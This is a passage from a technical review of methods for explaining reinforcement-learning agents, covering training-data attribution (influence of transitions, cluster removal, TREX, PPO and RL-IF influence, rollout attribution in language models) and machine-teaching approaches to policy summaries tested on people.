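Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the restriction to one cluster per decision as a limitation of the method. In Seaquest, the percentages in the table imply that, on average, 7.4 of the eight removals changed a given action, but the method attributes the action to only one cluster. Showing every cluster whose removal changed the action would at least be more honest, but it would explain very little when almost every removal changes the action.

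The opposite problem occurs when clusters can replace each other. Suppose one cluster contains falls into lava from the left and another contains falls from the right, and either is enough to teach the agent to keep away. Removing only one has no effect, so the method would rate both as unimportant, even though an agent retrained without either cluster would go into the lava. Clustering reduces this problem by grouping similar trajectories, but it can't solve it when quite different trajectories teach the agent the same behaviour.

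Testing every pair of clusters would detect such cases, but would take 28 more runs for Seaquest and 45 for the grid. Larger combinations soon become impractical. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) raises the same objection to leaving out one trajectory at a time, and proposes a way to share the computation across trajectories. It samples random subsets of the training trajectories and fits a model that predicts an agent's performance from the subset it learned from. Because each subset leaves out many trajectories, the model can detect combined effects that single removals miss. It predicts overall performance, so it would need adapting to explain a particular action. *TREX* also applies trajectory attribution to agents with several competing objectives, where a trajectory may help with one objective and harm another.

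## Other measures of influence on what was learned

Retraining the agent without a cluster of trajectories requires a full training run for each cluster and can't isolate the effect of a single recorded step. For some methods of estimating a policy's value, a formula gives the exact effect of deleting any one step without recomputing the estimate. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) uses such formulas to find the steps that most affect an estimate.

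### Single steps that decide how good a policy looks

A hospital may want to know how well a treatment policy would work before trying it on patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of what doctors did under their own policies. A few faulty records can distort the estimate, so Gottesman and colleagues measure the influence of each transition, a single recorded step with its state, action, reward and next state. If $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$, then

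$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v,\qquad \tilde I_j=\frac{|I_j|}{|\hat v|}$$

In their experiments, they flag a transition if deleting it would change the estimate by more than 5%.

Suppose the policy always moves right along a corridor with a start cell, a middle cell and a goal. The data contain two steps from the start cell, each with a reward of −0.1, and three from the middle cell. Two of these reach the goal and earn 1, while in the third the agent slips into lava and earns −1. Gottesman and colleagues most often use an estimator that averages over similar recorded steps. It gives the middle cell a value of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33 and the policy a value of −0.1 + 0.33 = 0.23.

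| Transition removed | Middle cell | Policy | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.23 | – | – |
| One step from the start | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 | 0% |
| One step to the goal | 0 | −0.10 | −0.33 | 143% |
| The slip into lava | 1 | 0.90 | +0.67 | 286% |

These figures can be found without recalculating the average. Removing a number $y$ from a list of $n$ numbers with average $m$ changes the average by $(m-y)/(n-1)$, which for the slip is (0.33 + 1)/2 = 0.67. Because the change is divided by $n-1$, steps in rarely recorded situations have much more influence. With 19 successes and one slip, deleting the slip would raise the policy's value only from 0.8 to 0.9. Gottesman and colleagues extend the rule to long chains of steps, where a change in one value alters the values before it. The relative figures need some care because they become very large when the policy's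 value is close to zero.

Influential steps often come in sequences. If only one recorded route leads to a high reward, deleting any step of it has the same effect as deleting the whole route, so an expert needs to see only one of its steps. An expert doesn't need to review a flagged step that leads to a state where nobody ever took the action the policy recommends, because the data can't support an estimate.

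In a simulator of tumour growth, the flags matched the accuracy of the estimates fairly well. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was less than 1% off. With less data, it flagged a sequence that led to a dead end, and the error was 38%. When patients responded more unpredictably, it flagged extreme outliers, and the error was 23%. A doctor could have recognised these as atypical, but no doctor took part in the test.

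A doctor took part in a test with real intensive care records. The researchers used 346 patient trajectories to build a policy for treating dangerously low blood pressure and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The method flagged six transitions. In one, blood pressure dropped sharply but the patient received no treatment, and deleting this transition would have changed the estimate by 29%. The doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, the patient deteriorated suddenly and treatment came one step later, which the doctor attributed to a wrongly recorded time.

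After the researchers corrected these two records, the method no longer flagged them. This only weakly supports the doctor's judgement, because replacing an unusual reading with a normal one would reduce the record's influence even if the reading had been genuine. The policy's true value is also unknown, so there is no way to tell whether the corrections improved the estimate.

Milani and colleagues list this method among those that find the training points behind an agent's behaviour. In the hospital test, however, the flagged steps came from the half of the data that the policy never learned from, so they influenced only what the researchers believed about the policy.

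The method can also score whole trajectories when the estimator is importance sampling, which weights each recorded trajectory by how likely the new policy is to produce it, relative to the policy that generated the data. But Gottesman and colleagues applied three versions of importance sampling to the same cancer data, and each gave a different set of five most influential trajectories. Anyone who calls a trajectory influential in a caption should therefore name the estimator.

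### Training states that carry weight in later decisions

Dao, Mishra and Lee, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* (2018), attached a second model, the monitor, to an agent while it trained. The monitor predicts the agent's Q-values by comparing the current state and action, $x$, with a store of earlier ones, called snapshots:

$$\hat Q(x)=\sum_i w_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the similarity between two situations, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of snapshot $i$. If the current situation has a similarity of 0.9 to a snapshot with weight 5 and 0.2 to one with weight −3, the predicted Q-value is 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9. The monitor discards snapshots that add little to its predictions and merges nearly identical ones. It stores new snapshots only when its predictions are clearly better than always predicting the average.

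By the end of training, the monitor had stored 764 snapshots for Pong, 221 of them with weights clearly different from zero. For Ms. Pac-Man, it had stored 993, 236 of them with such weights. The snapshots with the largest weights changed as the agents learned. In Pong, they first showed moments just before the agent lost a point, later how to return a nearby ball, and finally how to move when the ball was far away.

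Late in training on Ms. Pac-Man, two of the three most heavily weighted snapshots had positive weights and showed the agent heading for food despite a nearby ghost. Dao and colleagues believe this preference for food is the main reason such agents play worse than people. Dao and Lee (2019), in *Evidence-Based Debugging with DRL-Monitor*, treat this preference as a bug and suggest training the agent further on such evidence, but do not report testing this.

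A snapshot's weight is part of the monitor, not the agent. Nobody removed a snapshot from the agent's training to test its effect, and the agent might well have learned the same thing from a thousand similar frames. The snapshots are better understood as a compact description of what the agent valued at each stage than as the causes of its behaviour.

### Trade-offs between several objectives

Some agents have to balance objectives, such as running fast and saving energy, according to weights that the user chooses. Milani and colleagues had suggested breaking the reward into parts and finding the experiences that affect each part. *TREX*, published in March 2026, does something similar by adapting cluster removal to such agents. It has five steps:

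1. Run the trained agent for 25 episodes under each set of weights, with 5% of its actions chosen at random.
2. Cut the episodes into overlapping stretches of 20 steps and use the agent's own network to turn each into an embedding.
3. Group the embeddings with K-means, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are.
4. Train one new policy on all the stretches, as a stand-in for the agent, and one more without each cluster.
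5. Compare the rewards these policies earn with those of the stand-in.

If the stand-in earns $R^i$ on objective $i$ and the policy trained without cluster $c$ earns $R^i_c$, the relative loss is $\Delta R^i=(R^i-R^i_c)/R^i$. Two scores combine the losses, the second of them for two objectives with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\Delta R(c)=\sqrt{\sum_i(\Delta R^i)^2},\qquad \mathrm{RAS}(c)=\left|w_1\Delta R^1-w_2\Delta R^2\right|$$

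The first measures the overall change. The second, the reward attribution score, is high when removing a cluster helps one objective and harms the other. The table shows results for the running robot HalfCheetah with equal weights. The attribution scores in the table follow the definition above, and the published scores are twice as high because they leave out the weights.

| Cluster removed | Speed reward | Energy-saving reward | Attribution score |
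|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 | – |
| 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) | 0.20 |

The clips fit these figures. In cluster 0 the robot takes small, slow hops, so a policy trained without this cluster runs faster and uses more energy. The paper's discussion section gives the opposite result, but its table and its description of the clips agree with each other.

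The attribution score can miss behaviour that serves both objectives. The four-legged Ant robot earns separate rewards for distance along two axes. With equal weights, removing the cluster in which it runs diagonally reduced both rewards by 13–14%. These losses almost cancelled out in the attribution score, which was 0.004, although removing this cluster caused the largest overall change of the three. When the second axis had three times the weight of the first, removing the cluster of fast running along the second axis cut that axis's reward by 61%. For a swimming robot with equal weights, removing one cluster cut the speed reward by 68% but hardly affected energy saving.

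TREX applies to the stand-in, which can differ considerably from the agent. On the swimming task, with most of the weight on energy saving, the stand-in earned 70 for speed and the agent 51. That is a difference of 26% by the measure used for the clusters, nearly as large as the biggest effect of removing any cluster, which was 28%. The paper reports no repeated training runs or removals of random stretches, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, removing cluster 0 or 1 even raised the sum of the two equally weighted rewards by more than 7%.

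The clusters also consist of rollouts from the finished agent. The stand-in was trained on these rollouts, but the agent learned from a different dataset that TREX doesn't examine. The clips therefore show how the agent's behaviour affects each objective, but not what it learned that behaviour from.

### When the agent collects its own data

Both TREX and the formulas of Gottesman and colleagues need a fixed collection of data, which an online agent doesn't have. Suppose the grid agent falls into lava early in training and we want to know what would have happened without that record. The agent might fall in again in the next round and learn the same lesson, or it might wander elsewhere and discover a new goal. Which happens depends partly on chance, so repeating the experiment would produce different agents. The answer also depends on how long we wait before comparing the agents trained with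 and without the record, and on whether we keep the later recordings or let the agent collect new ones, so removing the record has no single effect until we settle these choices.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method in which the agent records a batch of experience with its current policy, learns from it and then collects a new batch. Within a round the batch is fixed. The influence of a record $z_i$ is the sum, over the updates that use it, of

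$$\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j,z_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the list of network weights at update $j$. The second gradient is the direction in which the record pushes the weights, and the first is the direction that would increase some target $f$. If the target's direction is (1, −1), a record that pushes in the direction (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1 and helps, while one that pushes in the direction (−1, 2) scores −3 and harms.

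Hu and colleagues use two targets. The first is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, which suits questions about why the agent acts as it does. The second is a proxy for total reward that uses advantages, estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In a small grid game, the records that were most harmful as measured by the second target often had badly wrong advantages. For example, a poor move could have a positive advantage, so the agent learned to repeat it.

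They also followed a driving agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with a car close in front. Once learning had nearly finished, the influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. A summary of how the behaviour arose should therefore draw on the first two phases.

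Removing harmful records in each round let agents match ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds. This is good evidence that the scores can improve training, but weaker evidence about whether the top records explain a behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened without a record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, supply such an interpretation. They define influence as the change in a target at the end of training after removing one use of one record and replaying everything that followed, including the collection of new data. Instead of replaying it, they estimate how the removal shifts the network's weights. If $d_0$ is the shift at the start of a later round and $d_j$ is the shift after update $j$ of that round, then

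$$d_j=A_j\,d_{j-1}+B_j\,d_0$$

The first term carries the shift through the next update. The second accounts for the different data the agent would collect in that round because it would start with a different policy.

In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found that some records of the craft steadying itself seemed harmful within one round but were beneficial over several. They also found that local scores tend to overrate records from late in an episode.

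Accuracy was tested by removing subsets of the data, retraining, and comparing the real effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.19 for the Ant robot and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, against 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. The higher correlations are still too weak to trust when choosing five records from thousands. Leaving out the second term made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds, which gave changes in data collection little time to build up.

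### Tracing a language model's behaviour to its rollouts

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, treating each response as a trajectory. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores responses by whether they push the model in the same direction as a set of good worked answers, and discards those that don't. Among responses with correct final answers, the discarded ones more often contained flawed or nonsensical reasoning. Shu and colleagues use the scores to improve training, so their results don't show where a particular behaviour came from.

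*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this directly by planting a behaviour. A short round of supervised training first taught a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word. Early in reinforcement learning, some responses containing the second word earned a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. The rewarded responses were therefore a cause of the behaviour, so a good attribution method should find them.

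The gradient-based methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything at all. About 40% of the responses they ranked highest had earned the bonus, over four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. In this kind of training, a group of responses changes the model only if their rewards differ, and the bonus created such differences.

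When Nautiyal scored individual responses and adjusted for their fluency, the results changed from run to run. Generating new responses from the same model reversed one conclusion. The gradients of the planted word alone gave a more consistent signal, which suggests tracing short passages instead of whole responses. These results make any attribution based on one training run hard to trust, though other setups might give better results, since the experiment used a single planted word and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards.

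### Turning influence into a summary

The methods differ in what they remove, and two of the five only estimate the effect of a removal.

| Method | Removed | Change measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | One recorded step | Estimated value of a fixed policy | A formula for each step |
| Dao and colleagues | Nothing | None; weight in a second model | Training the monitor alongside the agent |
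| TREX | A cluster of rollout stretches | Stand-in's reward on each objective | One training run per cluster and set of weights |
| Hu and colleagues | One record, by estimate | Direction of one round's update | Gradients for every record in the batch |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record, by estimate | Target after several rounds | A backward pass through the stored training history |

TREX is closest to producing a summary, because it already shows the stretch nearest each cluster's centre and would need to add only how common each cluster is. The other methods pick out single moments and would need to add the steps around them. The doctor in the hospital study could judge the suspicious blood pressure reading only because the display included the steps before and after it. The single-moment methods would also need to group similar moments, since 221 Pong snapshots are far too many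 to watch.

Summaries of online agents have to be planned before training starts. Liu and colleagues' calculation needs the batches and network weights from every update, which an ordinary training program may not keep. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the responses), so the tests on individual responses had to use newly generated text.

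## Choosing examples that let a viewer predict the agent

A training step can strongly influence an agent without helping a person predict what the agent will do next. If the aim is prediction, it makes sense to treat the summary as a lesson for the viewer and choose the $k$ examples after which the viewer predicts the agent most accurately.

Trying every candidate summary on people would take far too long. Researchers therefore use a viewer model, an algorithm that looks at a few examples and guesses the agent's whole policy. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* writes the task as

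$$\max_{T\subseteq\mathcal{D}}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |T|=k$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that viewer model $M$ reconstructs from the examples $T$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the two are, such as the share of unseen states in which both choose the same action. Researchers call this approach machine teaching. It is the inverse of machine learning, since it starts with the model the learner should end up with and looks for data that would produce it.

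### A viewer who infers goals

The technical name for inferring an agent's goal from its actions is inverse reinforcement learning, because the reasoning goes from behaviour back to rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and an extra $m$ points for crossing a patch of mud. The viewer knows this but doesn't know $m$. The robot could reach its destination in 4 steps through the mud, but it takes a dry route of 6 steps. If it always chooses the route that loses the fewest points, then $6\le 4+m$, so $m$ is at least 2. Elsewhere, the dry route takes 10 steps, and the robot walks 4 steps through the mud. Then $4+m\le 10$, so $m$ is at most 6.

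The two examples let the viewer predict what the robot will do in places they have never seen. It will cross a patch of mud to save 8 steps, but not to save only 1. The viewer can't yet tell whether it would cross to save 4. A hundred walks across dry floor would not help, because the robot would walk the same way whatever the penalty for crossing mud.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this reasoning to any number of features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum, $R(s)=\mathbf{w}^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state, such as whether it contains mud, and $\mathbf{w}$ gives the value of each. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when it could have taken $b$, the weights must satisfy

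$$\mathbf{w}^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)}\big)\ge 0$$

where $\mu^{(s,a)}$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking $a$ and then following its policy. In the first mud example, without discounting, the chosen route has two more steps and one less patch of mud. The weights are −1 for a step and −$m$ for mud, so the constraint is $-2+m\ge 0$, as before. Each such constraint divides the possible weights in two and rules out one side. The viewer can learn only relative values, because the scale of rewards isn't fixed.

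### How SCOT covers the constraints

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for a small set of trajectories that reveals every constraint a viewer needs:

1. Find the best policy for the agent's reward function, and the feature totals that follow from each action.
2. List the constraints that the whole policy implies.
3. Remove any constraint that follows from the others.
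4. Run the policy from each possible starting state and record which constraints each trajectory reveals.
5. Add the trajectory that reveals the most constraints still missing from the summary, and repeat until none are missing.

Suppose mud really costs the robot 3 points and there are four trajectories to choose from.

| Trajectory | What the robot does | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A | Takes 2 extra steps to avoid mud | $m\ge 2$ |
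| B | Crosses mud to save 4 steps | $m\le 4$ |
| C | Crosses mud to save 6 steps | $m\le 6$ |
| D | Makes the choices in A and B on one long journey | $2\le m\le 4$ |

SCOT drops the constraint $m\le 6$, which follows from $m\le 4$. It then picks D, which reveals both remaining constraints, and stops. If the budget allows more trajectories, the version in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* adds random ones.

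Picking the best trajectory at each step doesn't always give the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give a guarantee of $1-1/e$, or about 63%. When the number of trajectories is fixed, this figure usually means that the chosen trajectories reveal at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of the same size.

On 20 random grids, SCOT took about one second and chose 17 examples on average, each a single state and action. A learner given these examples chose the wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picks the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of possible weights. At its most accurate setting, it took almost three hours and chose only about eight examples, and the learner chose the wrong action in 18.6% of states. The method stops too early, partly because two examples may show equally good actions in the same state. The constraints then require the two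 actions to have equal values, and the weights that satisfy this form a flat slice with no volume. The method therefore stops, even though many different weights are still possible.

SCOT's examples teach a viewer only what they need to predict the agent in the environment used to select them. Someone who knows that $m$ is between 2 and 4 can't say whether the robot would cross three patches of mud to save 8 steps. If the robot never faces that choice in the environment, SCOT won't add an example to settle it.

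A more serious limitation for summaries of trained agents is that SCOT requires the reward function and assumes that the agent acts perfectly. Suppose the robot takes 4 extra steps to avoid mud in one place and crosses mud to save 2 steps in another. The first choice implies that the penalty for mud is equivalent to at least 4 steps and the second that it is equivalent to at most 2, so no reward function fits both. Someone evaluating the robot may need to see this inconsistency, but a viewer model built on the assumption of perfect decisions can't represent it.

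### A viewer who copies similar cases

A viewer who expects the agent to take the same actions in similar states is using imitation learning. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* introduced a way to choose summaries for such a viewer. The method uses a graph in which each state is a point and the links between states are weighted by similarity.

With two possible actions, the model gives each state in the summary a value of 1 if the agent took the first action there and 0 if it took the second. The value of every other state is the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by similarity $v$:

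$$f(s)=\frac{\sum_{s'}v(s,s')\,f(s')}{\sum_{s'}v(s,s')}$$

The model predicts the first action if the value is above 0.5. With more than two actions, it repeats the calculation for each action against all the others.

Suppose an agent treats only the three sickest of six patients. The patients are ranked from 1 (healthiest) to 6 (sickest), and each is linked to the patients directly above and below. If the summary shows patient 2 untreated and patient 5 treated, the values for patients 1 to 6 are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the model predicts every case correctly. If the summary instead shows patients 1 and 2, all the values are 0, and the model wrongly predicts that the three sickest will go untreated.

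The algorithm builds the summary one example at a time. It tries each candidate, recalculates the predictions and keeps the example that leaves the fewest errors in the states not shown. It can count the errors because it has access to the agent's real actions.

This method doesn't need a reward function, and it can handle mistakes, since a mistake is just another action to copy. Its weakness is the similarity measure. Two maps could look almost identical even though the detour around the mud is 2 steps longer on one and 4 steps longer on the other. A copying viewer would expect the same choice on both maps, but our robot would make opposite choices.

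### Teaching people how a car drives

People are less exact than SCOT assumes. Someone watching a car change lanes can't tell whether its path was the best one for a given set of priorities or just close to it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), some of whom worked on the Pong study of critical states a year later, examined this problem in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. They tried to teach people the driving style of a simulated car that was not very cautious about keeping its distance from other cars.

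They generated 21,216 situations on a three-lane road with one other car. In many of these, the agent's car could choose between two strategies, such as speeding up to merge in front of the other car or slowing down to merge behind it. The reward function weighed five features, including distance from the other car, acceleration and turning.

The exact viewer model discards every set of weights for which the observed path would be even slightly worse than the best one. Only one example was selected for this model, because no other candidate weights would have produced exactly the same path. Some approximate models keep a candidate if its best path is close enough to the observed one. Others keep every candidate but multiply its probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the paths. With $\lambda=1$, a candidate at a distance of 2 would keep about 14% of its probability,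 before rescaling. Huang and colleagues used three measures of distance: the difference in total reward, the difference in the cars' positions on the road, and whether the paths followed the same strategy.

The researchers recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen by one model. In each of six new situations, they then saw four possible paths, picked the one that best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if their choice was right and negative if it was wrong.

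The best results came from the model that compared positions on the road and discarded any candidate that was too far away. People taught with its examples did significantly better than those taught with the exact model ($p=0.025$). The other approximate models did not do much better than the exact one. Because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, the comparison probably makes approximate inference look better than it is. The number of examples shown had almost no correlation with people's scores, so the benefit did not seem to come from showing more of them.

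They then compared the best model with passive familiarisation, in which people watch the car in whatever situations arise. To simulate this, they showed 28 people eight random situations. The best model's examples led to higher scores, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.23$).

People who had seen the car use one strategy but never the alternative did worse on questions about the alternative than people who had seen neither. None of the models had predicted this. Those who had seen only one strategy seemed to assume that the car would always use it, much as viewers in the four-room experiment by Frost and colleagues expected a successful agent to succeed everywhere.

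Huang and colleagues therefore changed the method. When further examples would no longer make the correct weights much more probable to the viewer model, the new version adds examples of any strategies not yet shown. In a follow-up study with 53 people, this version did significantly better than passive familiarisation ($p=0.049$), but random examples that covered every strategy did not ($p=0.159$). The first result is only just significant and would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. There is better support for showing both sides of a choice, because people's scores in each type of situation closely tracked whether they had seen both strategies.

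### Which model fits people

The study behind *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* tested whether it matters which viewer model one assumes. The researchers made summaries for a copying viewer and for a goal-inferring viewer, then had each model reconstruct the policy from both kinds of summary. They did this in three settings:

- a nine-by-nine grid whose five colours carried rewards from −100 to 100
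- a small Pac-Man maze with one pellet and one ghost
- a simulator of HIV treatment with six blood measurements and two drugs that the agent could give or withhold

The table shows how often each model predicted the right action in unseen states, given the summaries that the researchers later showed to people. Each model usually did best with the summary made for it, but in Pac-Man the goal-inferring model did about as well with the copying summary as with its own.

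| Summary made for | Model that reconstructs the policy | HIV simulator | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copying | 89% | 63% |
| Copying | Inferring goals | 44% | 20% |
| Inferring goals | Copying | 76% | 24% |
| Inferring goals | Inferring goals | 91% | 91% |

Then 147 people took part through Mechanical Turk. Each saw one kind of summary for either the grid or the HIV simulator, predicted the agent's action in nine new states and described how they decided.

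In the HIV simulator, 78% of participants described some form of copying, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring a goal. Matching the summary to this reasoning improved predictions. People who saw the copying summary predicted 45% of actions correctly, compared with 33% for the other summary and 25% for guessing.

In the grid, people were right 38% of the time with one summary and 37% with the other, where guessing would have given 20%. 27% of people described inferring goals and 15% described copying, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. But even the people who described inferring goals did no better with the summary made for them than with the other one.

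The nine test states may have exaggerated the benefit of matching in the HIV simulator. Over all unseen states, the copying model was right 89% of the time with its own summary and 76% with the other, a gap of 13 percentage points. On the nine test states, its accuracy was 67% and 33%, a gap of 34 points. People who reasoned like the copying model would have shown a much larger difference on this test than across the agent's behaviour as a whole. The summaries also differed in form, as the copying summary showed 12 separate states while the other grouped 12 states into trajectories of three and so covered fewer distinct situations.

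People also used different features from the models. In the grid, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered. In the HIV simulator, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts instead of the individual measurements. A viewer model can use the right kind of reasoning and still predict people badly if it relies on features that they ignore.

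### When the viewer model may be wrong

Someone preparing a summary rarely knows how its viewers will reason. In a short paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, the same team (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) looked for summaries that would work under either model. They used the same three settings and varied the trajectory length and the maximum distance at which two states counted as similar.

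In the grid, no summary worked well for both models. In the other settings, some choices made a summary more useful to the model it wasn't made for. The copying model learned more from goal-inference summaries when the trajectories were short: two steps rather than more in Pac-Man, and two or three rather than four in the HIV simulator. Shorter trajectories probably helped because they spread the same number of states over more situations. The goal-inferring model learned more from copying summaries in the HIV simulator when they were made with a broader notion of similarity.

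Lage and colleagues found these summaries by comparing settings, not by searching for robust ones directly. A direct search could choose the summary with the best result under its least favourable viewer model:

$$\max_{T}\ \min_{M}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi^*\big)$$

Under this rule, the goal-inference summary is the better choice for the HIV simulator in the table above, because its worst result is 76% and the copying summary's is 44%. The copying summary would have the better average across viewers only if more than about 78% of them copied. That is also the share of participants who described copying, so the simulations give no clear reason to prefer either summary for such an audience. In the grid, the worst results are both low, at 20% and 24%. It would be better to ask viewers how they are reasoning, or to include some examples chosen for each model.

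### Lessons that adapt to the viewer

SCOT's efficiency can be a disadvantage when the learner is human. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on people with three small puzzles, one of them a delivery task with mud. Each participant saw two or three demonstrations per puzzle, then predicted the agent's route in new places. People were right 61% of the time after SCOT's demonstrations, compared with 65% or 67% after demonstrations that revealed less about the rewards. The differences were not significant, but people tended to rate SCOT's demonstrations as less informative. Trajectory D in the mud example shows why this might happen. It contains all the necessary information, but the viewer has to notice two choices on one journey and compare each with a route the robot didn't take.

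Presentation made a clearer difference. In a second study, Lee and colleagues showed some people demonstrations chosen to have little clutter and to change as little as possible from one to the next. These people got 45% of the hardest questions right, compared with 31% for people shown demonstrations chosen to be cluttered and dissimilar. Ordinary demonstrations would probably fall in between, so the practical benefit may be smaller.

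Their next method took account of what the viewer already believes. SCOT compares each route with routes that differ by one action, but Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) point out in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person may have other alternatives in mind. Someone who has seen the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid mud may think it will always avoid mud, and so expect it to take 4 extra steps when the detour is longer. If the penalty for crossing mud equals that of 3 steps, the robot will walk straight through, and the surprise makes this a good second example. The algorithm samples reward weights that the viewer might believe, predicts the route they would expect under each, and shows the demonstration that rules out the most beliefs.

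In a study with 212 people, this raised accuracy on hard questions from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. The overall effect was not significant, and people found that the lessons took more effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have surprised people too much.

A lesson planned in advance can't correct a misunderstanding that nobody expected. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added questions during the lesson and used the answers to decide what to show next. The system represents the viewer's beliefs with many particles, each a possible set of reward weights. When it shows the robot crossing mud to save 4 steps, it lowers the probability of particles in which crossing mud is worse than taking 4 extra steps, but doesn't discard them. If the viewer then predicts a long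 detour in a similar place, the system raises their probability again. It then shows the correct route, gives another example of the same trade-off and asks again.

They recruited 206 people, analysed data from 204 and compared three kinds of lesson:

| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, planned in advance | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, questions and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra examples and questions after mistakes | 0.24 |

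Regret is the difference in reward between the robot's route and the route the participant predicted, so lower is better. The fully adaptive lesson reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, a significant difference. The typical number of demonstrations and questions was the same in all three lessons, so the improvement didn't come from a longer lesson. Most of the improvement came from the harder of the two tasks, where the robot could take a detour to fetch a skateboard that reduced the reward lost on later steps.

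It is less clear that adaptation caused the improvement. Results for the lesson in the middle row did not differ significantly from those for either of the others, so practice at answering questions may account for much of the effect. A fairer test of adaptation would give some people the extra examples and questions that another participant's mistakes had triggered. People who had the adaptive lesson made better predictions but did not rate their own understanding any higher.

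The most recent study in this line, Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), tried exercises borrowed from mathematics teaching. Using a fixed set of demonstrations, it asked one group to explain their predictions, another to find and correct the error in a wrong route, and a third only to make predictions. Of 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test a day or so later. Both exercise groups improved slightly between tests while the third group got worse, and Narayan concludes that the exercises help people remember the policy. However, none of the differences between groups was significant, and the smallest group had only eight people in the second test.

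The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards also tended to predict the robot better. This supports modelling viewers as inferring the agent's goals in simple grid tasks, but the tasks may have encouraged that kind of reasoning. Lee and colleagues (2021) also found more signs of goal inference than of copying, and noted that their instructions had told people which features affected the reward. Participants in the HIV task, who mostly copied, saw unfamiliar measurements under invented names. A caption that explains what the agent gains and loses could therefore change how people generalise from a summary, and so which examples they need to see.

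## Choosing trajectories for a particular decision

A summary that helps people predict an agent's behaviour in general may not help them make a particular decision. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Empty roads are common, so a summary meant to improve overall prediction would include clips of them. A driver who has to decide when to take the wheel can ignore the habit, because it affects neither safety nor travel time.

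### Choosing between two agents

Watching a separate summary of each agent may not show how two agents differ. HIGHLIGHTS, which picks the moments where an agent's choice of action matters most, can produce nearly identical summaries for two good agents, because good agents tend to treat the same moments as important and act alike in them. Even if the summaries differ, the viewer can't tell what one agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

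Amitai and Amir's solution in *I Don't Think So* is an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which looks for states where the two agents choose different actions. It runs one agent, the Leader, in a simulator and consults the other, the Disagreer, along the way:

1. In each state, ask both agents what they would do. If they agree, carry on.
2. If they disagree, let the Disagreer continue alone for $h$ steps and record its path.
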